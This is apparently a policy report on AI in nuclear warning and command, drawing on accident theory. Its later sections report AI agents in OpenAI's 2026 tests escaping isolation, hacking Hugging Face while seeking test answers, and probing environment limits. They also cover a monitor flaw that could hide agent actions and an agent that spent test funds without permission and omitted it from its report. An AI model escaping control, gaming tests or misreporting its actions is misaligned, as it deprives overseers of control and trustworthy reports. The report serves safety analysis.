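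China's state news agency reported that Xi wanted China and the United States to ensure that AI "remains under human control", as quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" without giving details, according to WFTV's *China's nuclear buildup is 'hot and heavy,' Trump says*. More than a week later, Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted that neither side had explained how the agreement would work. The two leaders also issued a joint declaration with Russia's president, Vladimir Putin, that day. Croucher (2026), in *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration*, lists its main points as nuclear war, UN reform, fuel supplies and international courts, and does not include AI among them.

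The 2024 promise has therefore survived a change of American president, though in a looser form. In June 2026 US Senator Mark Kelly introduced two bills to preserve human judgement and accountability in military AI and to protect the skills of the people who use it. *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’* (Frudd, 2026) reports that Congress had passed neither by late November.

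Any of these governments would find it hard to check that the others were keeping their word. A satellite can photograph a missile silo, but it cannot detect whether an officer in a command post questions the software or obeys it. A government may also see an advantage in automation. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) argue in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* that AI could make nuclear threats more effective. An enemy generally has more reason to believe a threat of retaliation if no frightened official can stop the retaliation. But the lack of anyone to stop it would be disastrous after a false warning, which is a new form of Blair's conflict between readiness and safety.

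### One score from two sensors

A model could combine satellite and radar data and show a warning officer a single number, its confidence that an attack is under way. No government has announced exactly this design, but it would go only slightly further than the two American projects.

Perrow's theory draws attention to the information an officer loses when sensor readings are combined into one score. A score of 60 per cent might mean that both sensors had detected something faint, or that the satellite had detected a clear launch and the radar, which should have detected it too, had found nothing. In the second case the disagreement is the best clue that a sensor has failed, but an officer who has only the score cannot tell the two cases apart. Officers recognised the attack warnings of 1979 and 1980 as false largely because satellite data reached them without passing through NORAD's computers.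 If the model's output replaced that direct line, the officer's information about both sensors would depend on the model, even though the sensors themselves were still independent, and an error in the model would be a common-cause failure.

A second computer running the same model would not help much. It would guard against a broken chip, but if the model misread sunlight on a cloud, both copies would make the same mistake. Different models might make it too if their developers had trained them on the same data.

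The score could also hide the cause of an error. NORAD's staff needed days to trace the false messages of June 1980 to one machine, and even then could not make the suspected chip fail again. A large model has no single part that an engineer can remove and test. In a 2014 paper for UNIDIR about nuclear control in general, not AI, Borrie warned that automation can leave operators less able to correct small failures before they grow, or can hide the failures altogether.

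Whether AI gives officers more time to assess a warning depends on how the military uses the time it saves. If a model analyses a warning in ten seconds where people needed two minutes, the officer could spend the difference looking for reasons to doubt the warning. A commander could instead shorten the procedure by the same amount and treat the faster answer as a gain in readiness. The General Assembly expressed concern about "shortened action and response windows", and Williams fears that decisions may become so fast that people have to rely on AI to keep up. The technology alone does not determine the outcome, but military organisations have usually wanted more readiness, and launch on warning gives them a strong reason to shorten the procedure.

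A high score may also be far more likely to be false than true, because a real attack is so unlikely. NORAD held about 1,600 missile display conferences in 1979. Suppose that a model assessed that many ambiguous events a year and wrongly gave a high score to one in 1,000. It would produce 1.6 high-scoring false warnings a year. If the chance of a real attack that year was 1 in 1,000, and the model was certain to recognise one, the odds would be 1,600 to 1 that any given high score was false. An officer who had heard that the model was 99.9 per cent accurate might well believe that a high score was almost certainly correct.

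Designers can adjust the score for the rarity of attacks, but they would have to choose a figure for that rarity, and the right figure changes with politics. Agahi makes the related point that software may be good at detecting a launch but may lack the understanding of the political and military situation needed to decide whether the launch is a threat.

### Training, overriding and reporting

High-reliability theorists would focus more on the crew working with an AI model than on the model itself. The aircraft carriers that the Berkeley group studied were full of dangerous equipment, and their crews coped because they practised constantly, could challenge each other, and talked about mistakes. Each of these habits has an equivalent in nuclear warning and command.

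Crews could train on failures using a separate test system, where instructors could disconnect a radar, add glare to the satellite data or insert a simulated attack. Officers would learn from practice, as they could not from a written description of the software, what the score does when its inputs are wrong. But developers update models, and a new version may make different mistakes, so a crew that knew the old version well could trust the new one where it is unreliable. The Navy rebuilds its carrier crews every eighteen months, but the arresting wires on the deck do not suddenly start working differently. A careful organisation would therefore keep each version of the model unchanged for long periods and repeat the drills on the new version before switching to it.

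Officers would also need a way to override the score. An override button is not enough if the score has already gone to the next command post, as NORAD's false data did in November 1979. The system has to send the officer's own assessment with the score, and preferably the officer should record it before seeing the score. This would take a few seconds, but over time supervisors could count how often officers and the model disagreed and which was right.

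Such a record is useful only if people can report faults without blame. If an officer is reprimanded for wrongly dismissing a high score in an exercise, he and his colleagues will remember it. They may then follow the score even when they doubt it, because nobody is punished for agreeing with the system. Aviation solved a similar problem by having a body other than the regulator collect the reports and by protecting the people who filed them. Nuclear forces could copy this arrangement, although secrecy would make it harder to find an outside body to run it.

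These answers are practical and meet some of Perrow's objections, but they do not restore the second line of evidence. A crew that receives one number from one model has less evidence than the crews of 1979 had, however well it is trained.

### Would it have caught the old errors?

There is a real case for AI in warning systems. Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, revisit their earlier argument that AI brings opportunities as well as risks. According to Agahi, software could process more data than analysts can handle in a crisis, compare the heat of a suspected launch with recordings of known missiles, and detect unusual patterns in the readings that point to a faulty sensor. Since false warnings are a large part of the danger, filtering them out more reliably should make everyone safer.

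The known false warnings provide a rough test of this argument. The right-hand column lists judgements about what a filter that recognises missiles by their heat and movement would have done.

| False warning | Source of the error | Would the filter have helped? |
|---|---|---|
| Laredo, October 1962 | A satellite that looked like two missiles | Probably, from its speed and path |
| NORAD, November 1979 | A simulated attack on live displays | Probably not |
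| NORAD, June 1980 | A fault in outgoing messages | No, because the fault came after the analysis |
| Oko, September 1983 | Sunlight, probably reflected from clouds | Perhaps, if its training data included such glare |
| Olenegorsk, January 1995 | A large research rocket | Probably not, because it was a real rocket |

The filter works best when a sensor detects something that does not behave like a missile, and worst on NORAD's simulated attack. Nobody has recordings of a nuclear attack, so engineers would have to train the filter partly on simulations. It might therefore have given NORAD's test data a higher score the more realistic they were.

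Fault-detection software might have caught the false alarms of 1979 and 1980, when displays showed an attack that the sensors had not detected, but it would not have needed machine learning. After June 1980 NORAD installed programs that compared its outgoing messages with the incoming data, a simple check whose code engineers can inspect line by line. The case for using AI to reduce false alarms is therefore strongest for noisy sensor data, where simple rules work badly and people are slow.

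### Leveson's case for leaving it out

Nancy Leveson, the systems engineer who criticised both schools, argues in *An Engineering Perspective on Avoiding Inadvertent Nuclear War* (2019) that only the most rigorous engineering belongs in nuclear command and control. Engineers assure a system by producing good evidence in advance that it will behave safely. Leveson concludes that technology nobody can assure, such as AI, should be prohibited in nuclear command and control, and that engineers should use as little software as possible where hardware is easier to assure.

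She starts with the safety of the bombs, whose designers relied on simple mechanical devices and three principles: isolation, incompatibility and inoperability. Roughly, isolation means that a barrier keeps stray electricity away from the detonators, incompatibility means that no accident would plausibly produce the arming signal, and inoperability means that a vital part stops working in a fire or crash before the barrier does. People can examine the mechanical devices and understand every way they might behave.

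Complex software can cause an accident even when every part works as specified. Leveson describes a test in which a Navy pilot, as instructed, aimed at the aircraft ahead of him and tried to fire a dummy missile. An antenna was in the way, so the software, which could substitute a better-placed missile for the one the pilot had chosen, fired a live one. Apparently nobody knew that it would do this. An investigator would have found no broken part, because the software had worked as specified and the pilot had followed his orders.

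This undermines the usual way of calculating safety, in which engineers estimate how often each part fails and combine the results. The method assumes that failures happen at random, but a software error happens every time the same input occurs, and nobody knows how often that will be. Leveson advocates newer methods that analyse how the parts control and affect one another, and she reports that carmakers already use them widely. But she does not think even these methods can make AI trustworthy in the foreseeable future.

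The earlier figures show how hard it would be to verify the model's reliability. A high score would be as likely to be true as false only if the model gave no more than one false high score in 1.6 million events. By the rule of thumb used for the bomber flights of 1962, engineers would need about 4.8 million events without an error to show with 95 per cent confidence that the error rate was that low. At 1,600 events a year, this would take 3,000 years. Simulations could generate that many events within days, but they would test the model only on situations that somebody had thought of.

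Leveson's objection is about proving that a system is safe, so the enormous improvement in AI since 2019 does not by itself answer it. A model that performs much better may be no easier to prove safe. Better ways of verifying what a model will do would answer her objection.

Her account of the past is less convincing. She attributes the absence of disaster mostly to conservative engineering, and cites Thule and Palomares as accidents in which no bomb detonated. That explanation fits the later bombs much better than it fits the warning system. In the 1970s, Sandia's engineers named the B28, the type of bomb at Thule, as one that needed urgent attention. The warning system was never simple. NORAD's computers ran on more than ten million instructions by 1981, and people caught the computers' errors.

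A prohibition also has to be judged against the reliability of the people it would leave in charge. Borrie notes that Sagan found ill-discipline, alcoholism, drug abuse and mental illness among personnel who worked with nuclear weapons. If a filter would correct a tired operator's mistakes, leaving it out also carries a risk. Leveson could reply that organisations have decades of experience with tired operators but none with the failures of a new model in a nuclear crisis.

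The hardest question for Leveson's proposal is where the prohibition on AI should end. Even if engineers kept AI out of every computer at NORAD, the president could still receive an intelligence report, based on AI analysis, that the enemy was preparing to strike. A false warning would then reach someone who already expected an attack. Leveson writes that observers decide where to draw a system's boundary, and a boundary around only the warning computers would miss part of the danger. Her rule still makes sense for the software that produces the warning, because AI's benefits there are limited and an error could pass through every later stage.

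### What a human in the loop needs

A "human in the loop" means only that some step requires a person. That person is useful if they have time to think, evidence that does not come from the machine they are checking, and permission to reject its output. People often cite Stanislav Petrov, who dismissed the Soviet alarm of 1983, as proof that a human in the loop is a safeguard, but a system can have one without meeting these conditions.

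Petrov met the three conditions less fully than the story implies. He decided within minutes, without evidence from outside the satellite system, and accounts of his instructions conflict. His success does not show that the conditions are unnecessary. He did have one independent source, his own background knowledge, but he still put the odds of a real attack at 50-50, so a government that relied on officers in his position would be depending on something close to a guess.

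His distrust of a new and faulty computer would also be hard to reproduce with a model that worked well, because a better model would give officers less practice in contradicting it.

An officer who often defers to a model's score will miss more of its false warnings, even though the organisation chart still has a human in the loop. Suppose that a model produces one false warning a year, and that an officer who judges each one for himself misses one in ten. A false warning would get past him once in ten years. If he instead accepted the score eight times out of ten and judged only the other two for himself, he would miss 0.8 + (0.2 × 0.1) = 0.82 of the false warnings, or about one every fifteen months.

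During the 2026 war with Iran, American forces used AI to analyse intelligence and identify possible targets, which greatly reduced the time needed for targeting. On 28 February a strike on an elementary school in Minab killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. Agahi uses the strike to warn against relying on AI-generated assessments without properly checking the intelligence behind them. The parallel with nuclear warning is loose, and bad intelligence misled officers long before they had AI. But the strike is a reminder that a person can approve an action without having had a real chance to find the error.

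The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) calls for agreements that turn the broad principle of human control into operational safeguards. The three conditions could serve as a starting point, since an inspector with access could check each of them:

| Condition | How a government could fail to meet it while keeping a human in the loop | What an inspector could check |
|---|---|---|
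| Time | Commanders shorten the procedure as the software gets faster | Minutes between the first score and the decision in exercises |
| Independent evidence | The officer sees only the combined score | Whether raw satellite and radar data reach him by a route that bypasses the model |
| Permission to disagree | The rules allow him to object, but careers suffer when he does | How often officers override the score, and what happens to them afterwards |

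Even when all three conditions hold, an officer can do little if the war plan depends on launching quickly. A promise of human control therefore addresses only part of the problem if launch on warning remains in place.

Williams proposes that governments examine these matters through fail-safe reviews, independent and periodic checks on whether nuclear and related systems are safe from accidental, inadvertent or unauthorised use. She wants every nuclear-armed country to conduct new ones because AI may undermine assumptions behind the older reviews, including the assumption that engineers can adequately test the technology. She also notes that most developers of advanced models know little about how nuclear forces work, and that many of the officials who run or oversee those forces know little about advanced AI. A review could at least bring the two groups together.

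This remedy is in the spirit of high-reliability theory and would supply some of the outside scrutiny that nuclear forces have lacked. But it follows from Williams's own argument that reviewers cannot certify a model as safe if nobody can adequately test it. They could still find out where the military uses AI, whether officers have a separate source of evidence, and which uses to stop. They would also need the power to make someone act on their findings. GAO's auditors began warning about NORAD's computers in 1978, but the simulated attack still appeared on the screens a year later.

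## AI developers as high-reliability organisations

Fail-safe reviews can examine how officers use an AI model, but its developer makes many of the important decisions before the armed forces receive it. Since at least 2018, writers on AI have applied both accident theories to the organisations that build and use the technology, mostly with civilian uses in mind.

### High reliability for people and machines

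In *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations*, Dietterich (2018) observes that every AI system works inside some human organisation. He argues that in dangerous uses, the people and the software together must function as a high-reliability organisation. He lists five habits of such organisations, taken from a 1999 research summary by Karl Weick and two co-authors: they worry about failures they have not yet seen, distrust simple explanations, keep a few people closely aware of what the system is doing, practise improvising, and let anyone raise an alarm and halt work.

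Dietterich's short note offers one worked example. South Wales Police used face recognition at 15 public events and found 234 people with outstanding arrest warrants. The software also raised 2,451 false alarms, about 91 per cent of the total. Dietterich thinks a careful police force could cope by having people check every alarm, but an officer with a body camera, facing someone he believes to be armed, could not. He concludes that nobody should deploy AI where the surrounding organisation cannot achieve high reliability. The software might be equally inaccurate in both settings, but the second is much more tightly coupled. Coupling explains his example better than complexity does, but his summary of Perrow mentions only complexity.

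He also wants AI to watch the staff for complacency and overconfidence, and to have the power to halt operations. This is less convincing, because it adds another fallible system and halting is not always safe.

Williams and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures*, combine the two theories in a guide to assessing AI before it fails. They argue that giving AI a larger part in a system makes the system harder for operators to understand, and so makes normal accidents more likely. To reconcile the theories, they draw on Shrivastava and his co-authors and on the idea of practical drift, in which staff gradually replace written procedures with shortcuts that work well in quiet conditions. When an emergency then requires everyone to act together quickly, their separate habits no longer fit together. On this account, high-reliability theory explains how organisations resist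 drift, and normal accident theory explains what happens to those that have drifted too far.

However, an investigator can nearly always find drift after an accident, and Williams and Yampolskiy's own data do not test the idea. They reviewed 92 incidents in a public database of AI failures and judged that only eight involved malice. This is a good reason to study AI failures as accidents, but it does not show which theory explains them. They also wrote that AI could do harm only with power that people had put directly in its control. This was reasonable in 2021, but events in July 2026 made it outdated.

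### Lessons from older disasters

*Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, July 2026) argues that disasters such as Chernobyl came from known hazards that organisations failed to act on for social, political and economic reasons, and were not freak accidents. It lists six lessons that AI developers have yet to learn: organisations underestimate risk, reward growth over safety, rush all the time, suppress bad news, assume that safe parts make a safe system, and leave operators to take the blame. The American submarine *Scorpion*, for example, sank after the Navy had cut safety work from an overhaul to get it back into service sooner. In one of the paper's AI examples, developers of a healthcare model used past spending to estimate how ill patients were, and so underestimated the needs of Black patients, who spend less on care for equivalent conditions.

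*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, September 2026) makes a narrower argument. Its title comes from the sociologist Diane Vaughan's study of the space shuttle *Challenger*. Deviance becomes normal when people break a safety norm repeatedly, nothing terrible happens, and they stop seeing the behaviour as a breach. Engineers had recorded erosion of the seals in the shuttle's booster rockets for years, but each safe flight made the next one easier to approve. On the night before the launch in January 1986, the engineers who objected to flying in the cold had to prove that it was unsafe.

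Barkett and colleagues identify four causes of this process in *Challenger*, Three Mile Island and the Boeing 737 MAX crashes: pressure to produce, reassurance from past success, poor internal communication, and regulators who grow too close to the industry. They argue that all four now affect the leading AI companies, but their evidence about the companies is much thinner than their evidence about the disasters. They cite the departures of safety researchers and revisions to safety policies, then acknowledge that a company learning from experience might produce the same record. They suggest checking whether a company's policies change after new safety information, which would indicate learning, or after a competitor's move, which would indicate normalisation, but they leave that test to future work.

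The lessons in both papers come from disasters, so neither paper can show how often the same pressures exist where nothing goes wrong. Roberts acknowledged the reverse problem in the Berkeley studies, which started with successful organisations.

*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, July 2026) applies the standards of aviation and nuclear engineering to safety research. Navaie examined ten papers on alignment, the work of making AI behave acceptably, and found that none cited an independent replication, audit or outside test of its central claim. He coded the papers alone, and this pilot sample is so small that the true share of papers citing such a check could be as high as 28 per cent. Even that would be low for research that companies may rely on when they decide whether a model is safe to run.

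### OpenAI's agents in 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well experimental models could find and exploit weaknesses in software. The models ran as agents, pursuing a goal over many steps without a person directing each one, and OpenAI had tried to isolate them from the internet. They got out and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, Hugging Face's investigators recovered about 17,600 of the agents' actions from 9 to 13 July and believe the agents were looking for the answers to their test instead of working on it.

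On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success, for the latest models intended for release. OpenAI also kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold. It cited the attack and early evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might have critical cyber capabilities. Eight days later, it published its account of the attack. It also commissioned a separate outside report, though at least one critic objected that OpenAI could redact it.

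On 20 September a research model exploited a configuration error and gained limited internet access. OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models and resumed it on 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). In November, Inc. Russia (2026) described uncertainty about the release of GPT-6.2 Astra and reports of a delay, but OpenAI had not confirmed that any delay was connected to the incidents.

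California sued OpenAI on 16 November. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* sets out the state's case, which no court has yet tested. The two sides explain the July attack much as rival accident theorists might. According to Inc. Russia's summary, OpenAI blamed an unusual combination of test conditions, a very persistent model and the interaction of several agents, which is close to Perrow's definition of a normal accident. The attorney general calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and blames the company's culture, as Kroll and colleagues would. Each side has an interest in its explanation, because the state's case is stronger if the attack was foreseeable.

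Some evidence supports the state's view. In a July post about a new model, OpenAI wrote that earlier models had stopped when they reached the limits of their environment, but this one often kept trying, including by looking for ways around those limits. If the staff who planned the July tests already knew this, they were familiar with one part of the unusual combination.

### Sagan's four questions

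None of these sources applies Sagan's four conditions to OpenAI, so the comparison below is this report's own, as is the later comparison with nuclear command.

On leaders' priorities, OpenAI did give up some speed. It wrote in August that the new security work had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", and estimated that monitoring added roughly 20 per cent to the computing being monitored. But some of the restrictions shifted work to other models instead of stopping it. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that after OpenAI restricted its Astra models in August, their share of computing fell by about 59 per cent in a week, but a rise of about 17 per cent for other models offset most of the decline. OpenAI acknowledged that the pause had not halted all research.

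OpenAI paused only after something had gone wrong, much as NORAD got its separate test facility only after the false warning of 1979. By Barkett and colleagues' test, the timing still counts in OpenAI's favour because the changes followed safety incidents rather than a rival's launch, but a few months of decisions are very little evidence.

The evidence on independent checks is worse for OpenAI. The company relies on monitoring, alignment training, and security measures that limit what a model can reach, but these safeguards were not independent in July. The main model involved was running with reduced safeguards. The test measured how well agents could break into software, and because the isolation around them was also software, a model that did well on the test was also better equipped to escape. Monitoring might have caught the escape, but OpenAI did not then monitor every run in which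 models used tools. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) adds that the company admitted not monitoring its agents in ways its researchers considered important.

According to the complaint, OpenAI learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it days later. Hugging Face served as an independent check only because it was the victim, whereas the satellite feeds that exposed NORAD's error in 1979 were there by design.

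OpenAI's new monitoring starts with detectors that inspect a model's internal activity and pass suspicious cases to automated investigators. The company expects models to do most of its security work soon, "including defending against other models". If the monitors and the agents come from similar training, a common cause could make both fail. In October, two outside safety groups, METR and Redwood Research, reported a more ordinary flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. OpenAI told the groups it had repaired every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs.

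Outsiders had already examined OpenAI before the attack. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot assessment of the agents that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta used internally. OpenAI has since agreed to give four research groups access to its systems, but one of them, Apollo Research, can study only models and training periods agreed in advance, and OpenAI can withhold material. Rochlin's criterion was that outsiders notice at once when performance slips, which they can't do if the company decides what they see.

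Local authority looks stronger in the written rules. Under the rules OpenAI described in August, a likely breach of a critical security boundary alerts staff, who have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, they are supposed to pause the activity. Kroll and colleagues argue that permission to raise a concern achieves little unless the organisation has agreed beforehand to treat the concern as decisive. This rule is an agreement of that kind. Yet California alleges that on 20 September OpenAI detected the agent's behaviour within minutes, but the run continued for another two hours before human reviewers intervened. If that is right, either the rule did not cover the run or people did not apply it in time.

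AI developers have less excuse for delay than NORAD, because stopping a training run costs money but leaves no country undefended. A junior engineer could therefore have the same authority to stop a run that a sailor has to wave off a landing on an aircraft carrier. The engineer would also need to feel free to use it. NPR reports that the state accuses OpenAI of discouraging employees from speaking up about safety. If a court upheld that charge, it would matter a great deal to the Berkeley group.

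### Did OpenAI learn?

The two escapes differ in ways that suggest some learning:

| | July | 20 September |
|---|---|---|
| How OpenAI found out | Hugging Face told it | Its own monitoring |
| Time before it found out | Days | Minutes, as the state alleges |
| Duration | About two and a half days inside Hugging Face | About two hours after detection, as the state alleges |
| What the agents reached | Another company's internal systems | An outside chatbot |

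OpenAI had become much faster at noticing an escape, but it had not prevented one. Blair gives a similar account of American missile warning after 1980.

During the second pause, OpenAI also set teams of agents to attack its own research environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws that let them escape, move between systems and reach the internet. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* quotes OpenAI's conclusion that it had found no route agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. Optimists can cite the exercise as the kind of simulation the Berkeley group recommends, but pessimists can reply that the flaws remained after OpenAI had spent weeks strengthening these environments in the summer.

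Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Alerts Over 100 Organisations About Unauthorised AI Agent Activity* (2026) reports that OpenAI is also reviewing roughly 50 petabytes of past data and has notified more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. Few of the military commands in Sagan's book voluntarily disclosed anything comparable. But California says OpenAI admitted to losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing, although it had publicly reported 27 cases. The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026) reports California's complaint that OpenAI answered its subpoenas mostly with public material and redacted letters. OpenAI replies that its effort has been "extensive and transparent" and that the lawsuit singles it out over a problem every major developer has found.

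A company that searches harder finds more incidents, so the number 80 does not show that incidents were becoming more common. Suppose a developer has 90 incidents a month and detects a tenth of them, so it counts 9. If it then reduces the true number to 30 and detects nine-tenths of them, it counts 27. Its published figure has tripled even though the true number has fallen by two-thirds. Anyone judging OpenAI's progress would need to know when each incident happened as well as when the company found it.

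Learning also depends on accurate reports, and AI agents now write some of them. *OpenAI Agent Used Test Crypto Wallet Without Permission* (Ofonagoro, 2026) describes a research agent that spent test funds without authorisation and left the spending out of its report. The episode was minor, but it illustrates Williams and Yampolskiy's warning that an AI which gives a misleading account of a fault is harder to repair than one which reports only that something is wrong.

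### Differences from nuclear command

Strategic Air Command had an enemy but no commercial competitors. An AI company that pauses alone may lose customers, staff and investors to a company that does not, so its leaders have a reason to keep pauses short. But because of competition, several organisations also run similar systems and could learn from each other's accidents. NPR notes that Anthropic and Meta have both found their AI systems hacking into places they should not have entered. Barkett and colleagues recommend a shared, no-fault reporting scheme like the one in aviation, and these incidents are a good argument for it, though they do little to excuse OpenAI.

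Financial interests also complicate outside scrutiny. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) cites an August report that California had attracted $366 billion of AI-related venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, and that this had helped turn the state's deficit into a surplus. Barkett and colleagues consider the erosion of independent oversight perhaps the most advanced of the four problems they identify. California's decision to sue despite its financial interest is some evidence against their view, though the state acted only after the accident.

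Developers also replace their systems much faster than armed forces do. A carrier's constantly changing crew handles much the same aircraft, while the same staff at OpenAI may have to handle a new model. Isolation that was adequate for a model that gave up at the first obstacle became inadequate for one that kept trying, and this did not require anyone to take a shortcut. Practical drift therefore explains only part of the problem, because the hazard can change while staff follow the same procedures.

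A deeper difference is that the agents are persistent. Perrow's failures combine by chance, whereas an agent can search for a combination that works. Navaie makes the related point that AI safety has an adversarial side which high-reliability engineering largely does not face. If each random attempt had a 1 in 10,000 chance of getting past every barrier, a single attempt would almost certainly fail, but an agent that made 17,600 independent attempts, the number of actions Hugging Face recovered, would have about an 83 per cent chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.9999¹⁷⁶⁰⁰). Most of the real actions were surely not attempts to escape, and real attempts would not be independent, but the calculation shows why a barrier that rarely fails by accident may not hold against an agent.

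AI developers have enough failures to analyse statistically, unlike students of nuclear war. If a company recorded 80 losses of control in one period and 50 in an equally long period after a reform, chance alone would produce a gap that large only about one time in a hundred. Researchers could also compare companies and check whether those that met Sagan's four conditions improved faster. They would have to hold detection effort constant and count a burst of incidents from one flaw as a single event. Even then, they might learn little from a fall in small escapes about the risk of a very large one. The comparison would also require OpenAI and its competitors to publish the date and cause of every incident, including the more than fifty that California says OpenAI has not made public.
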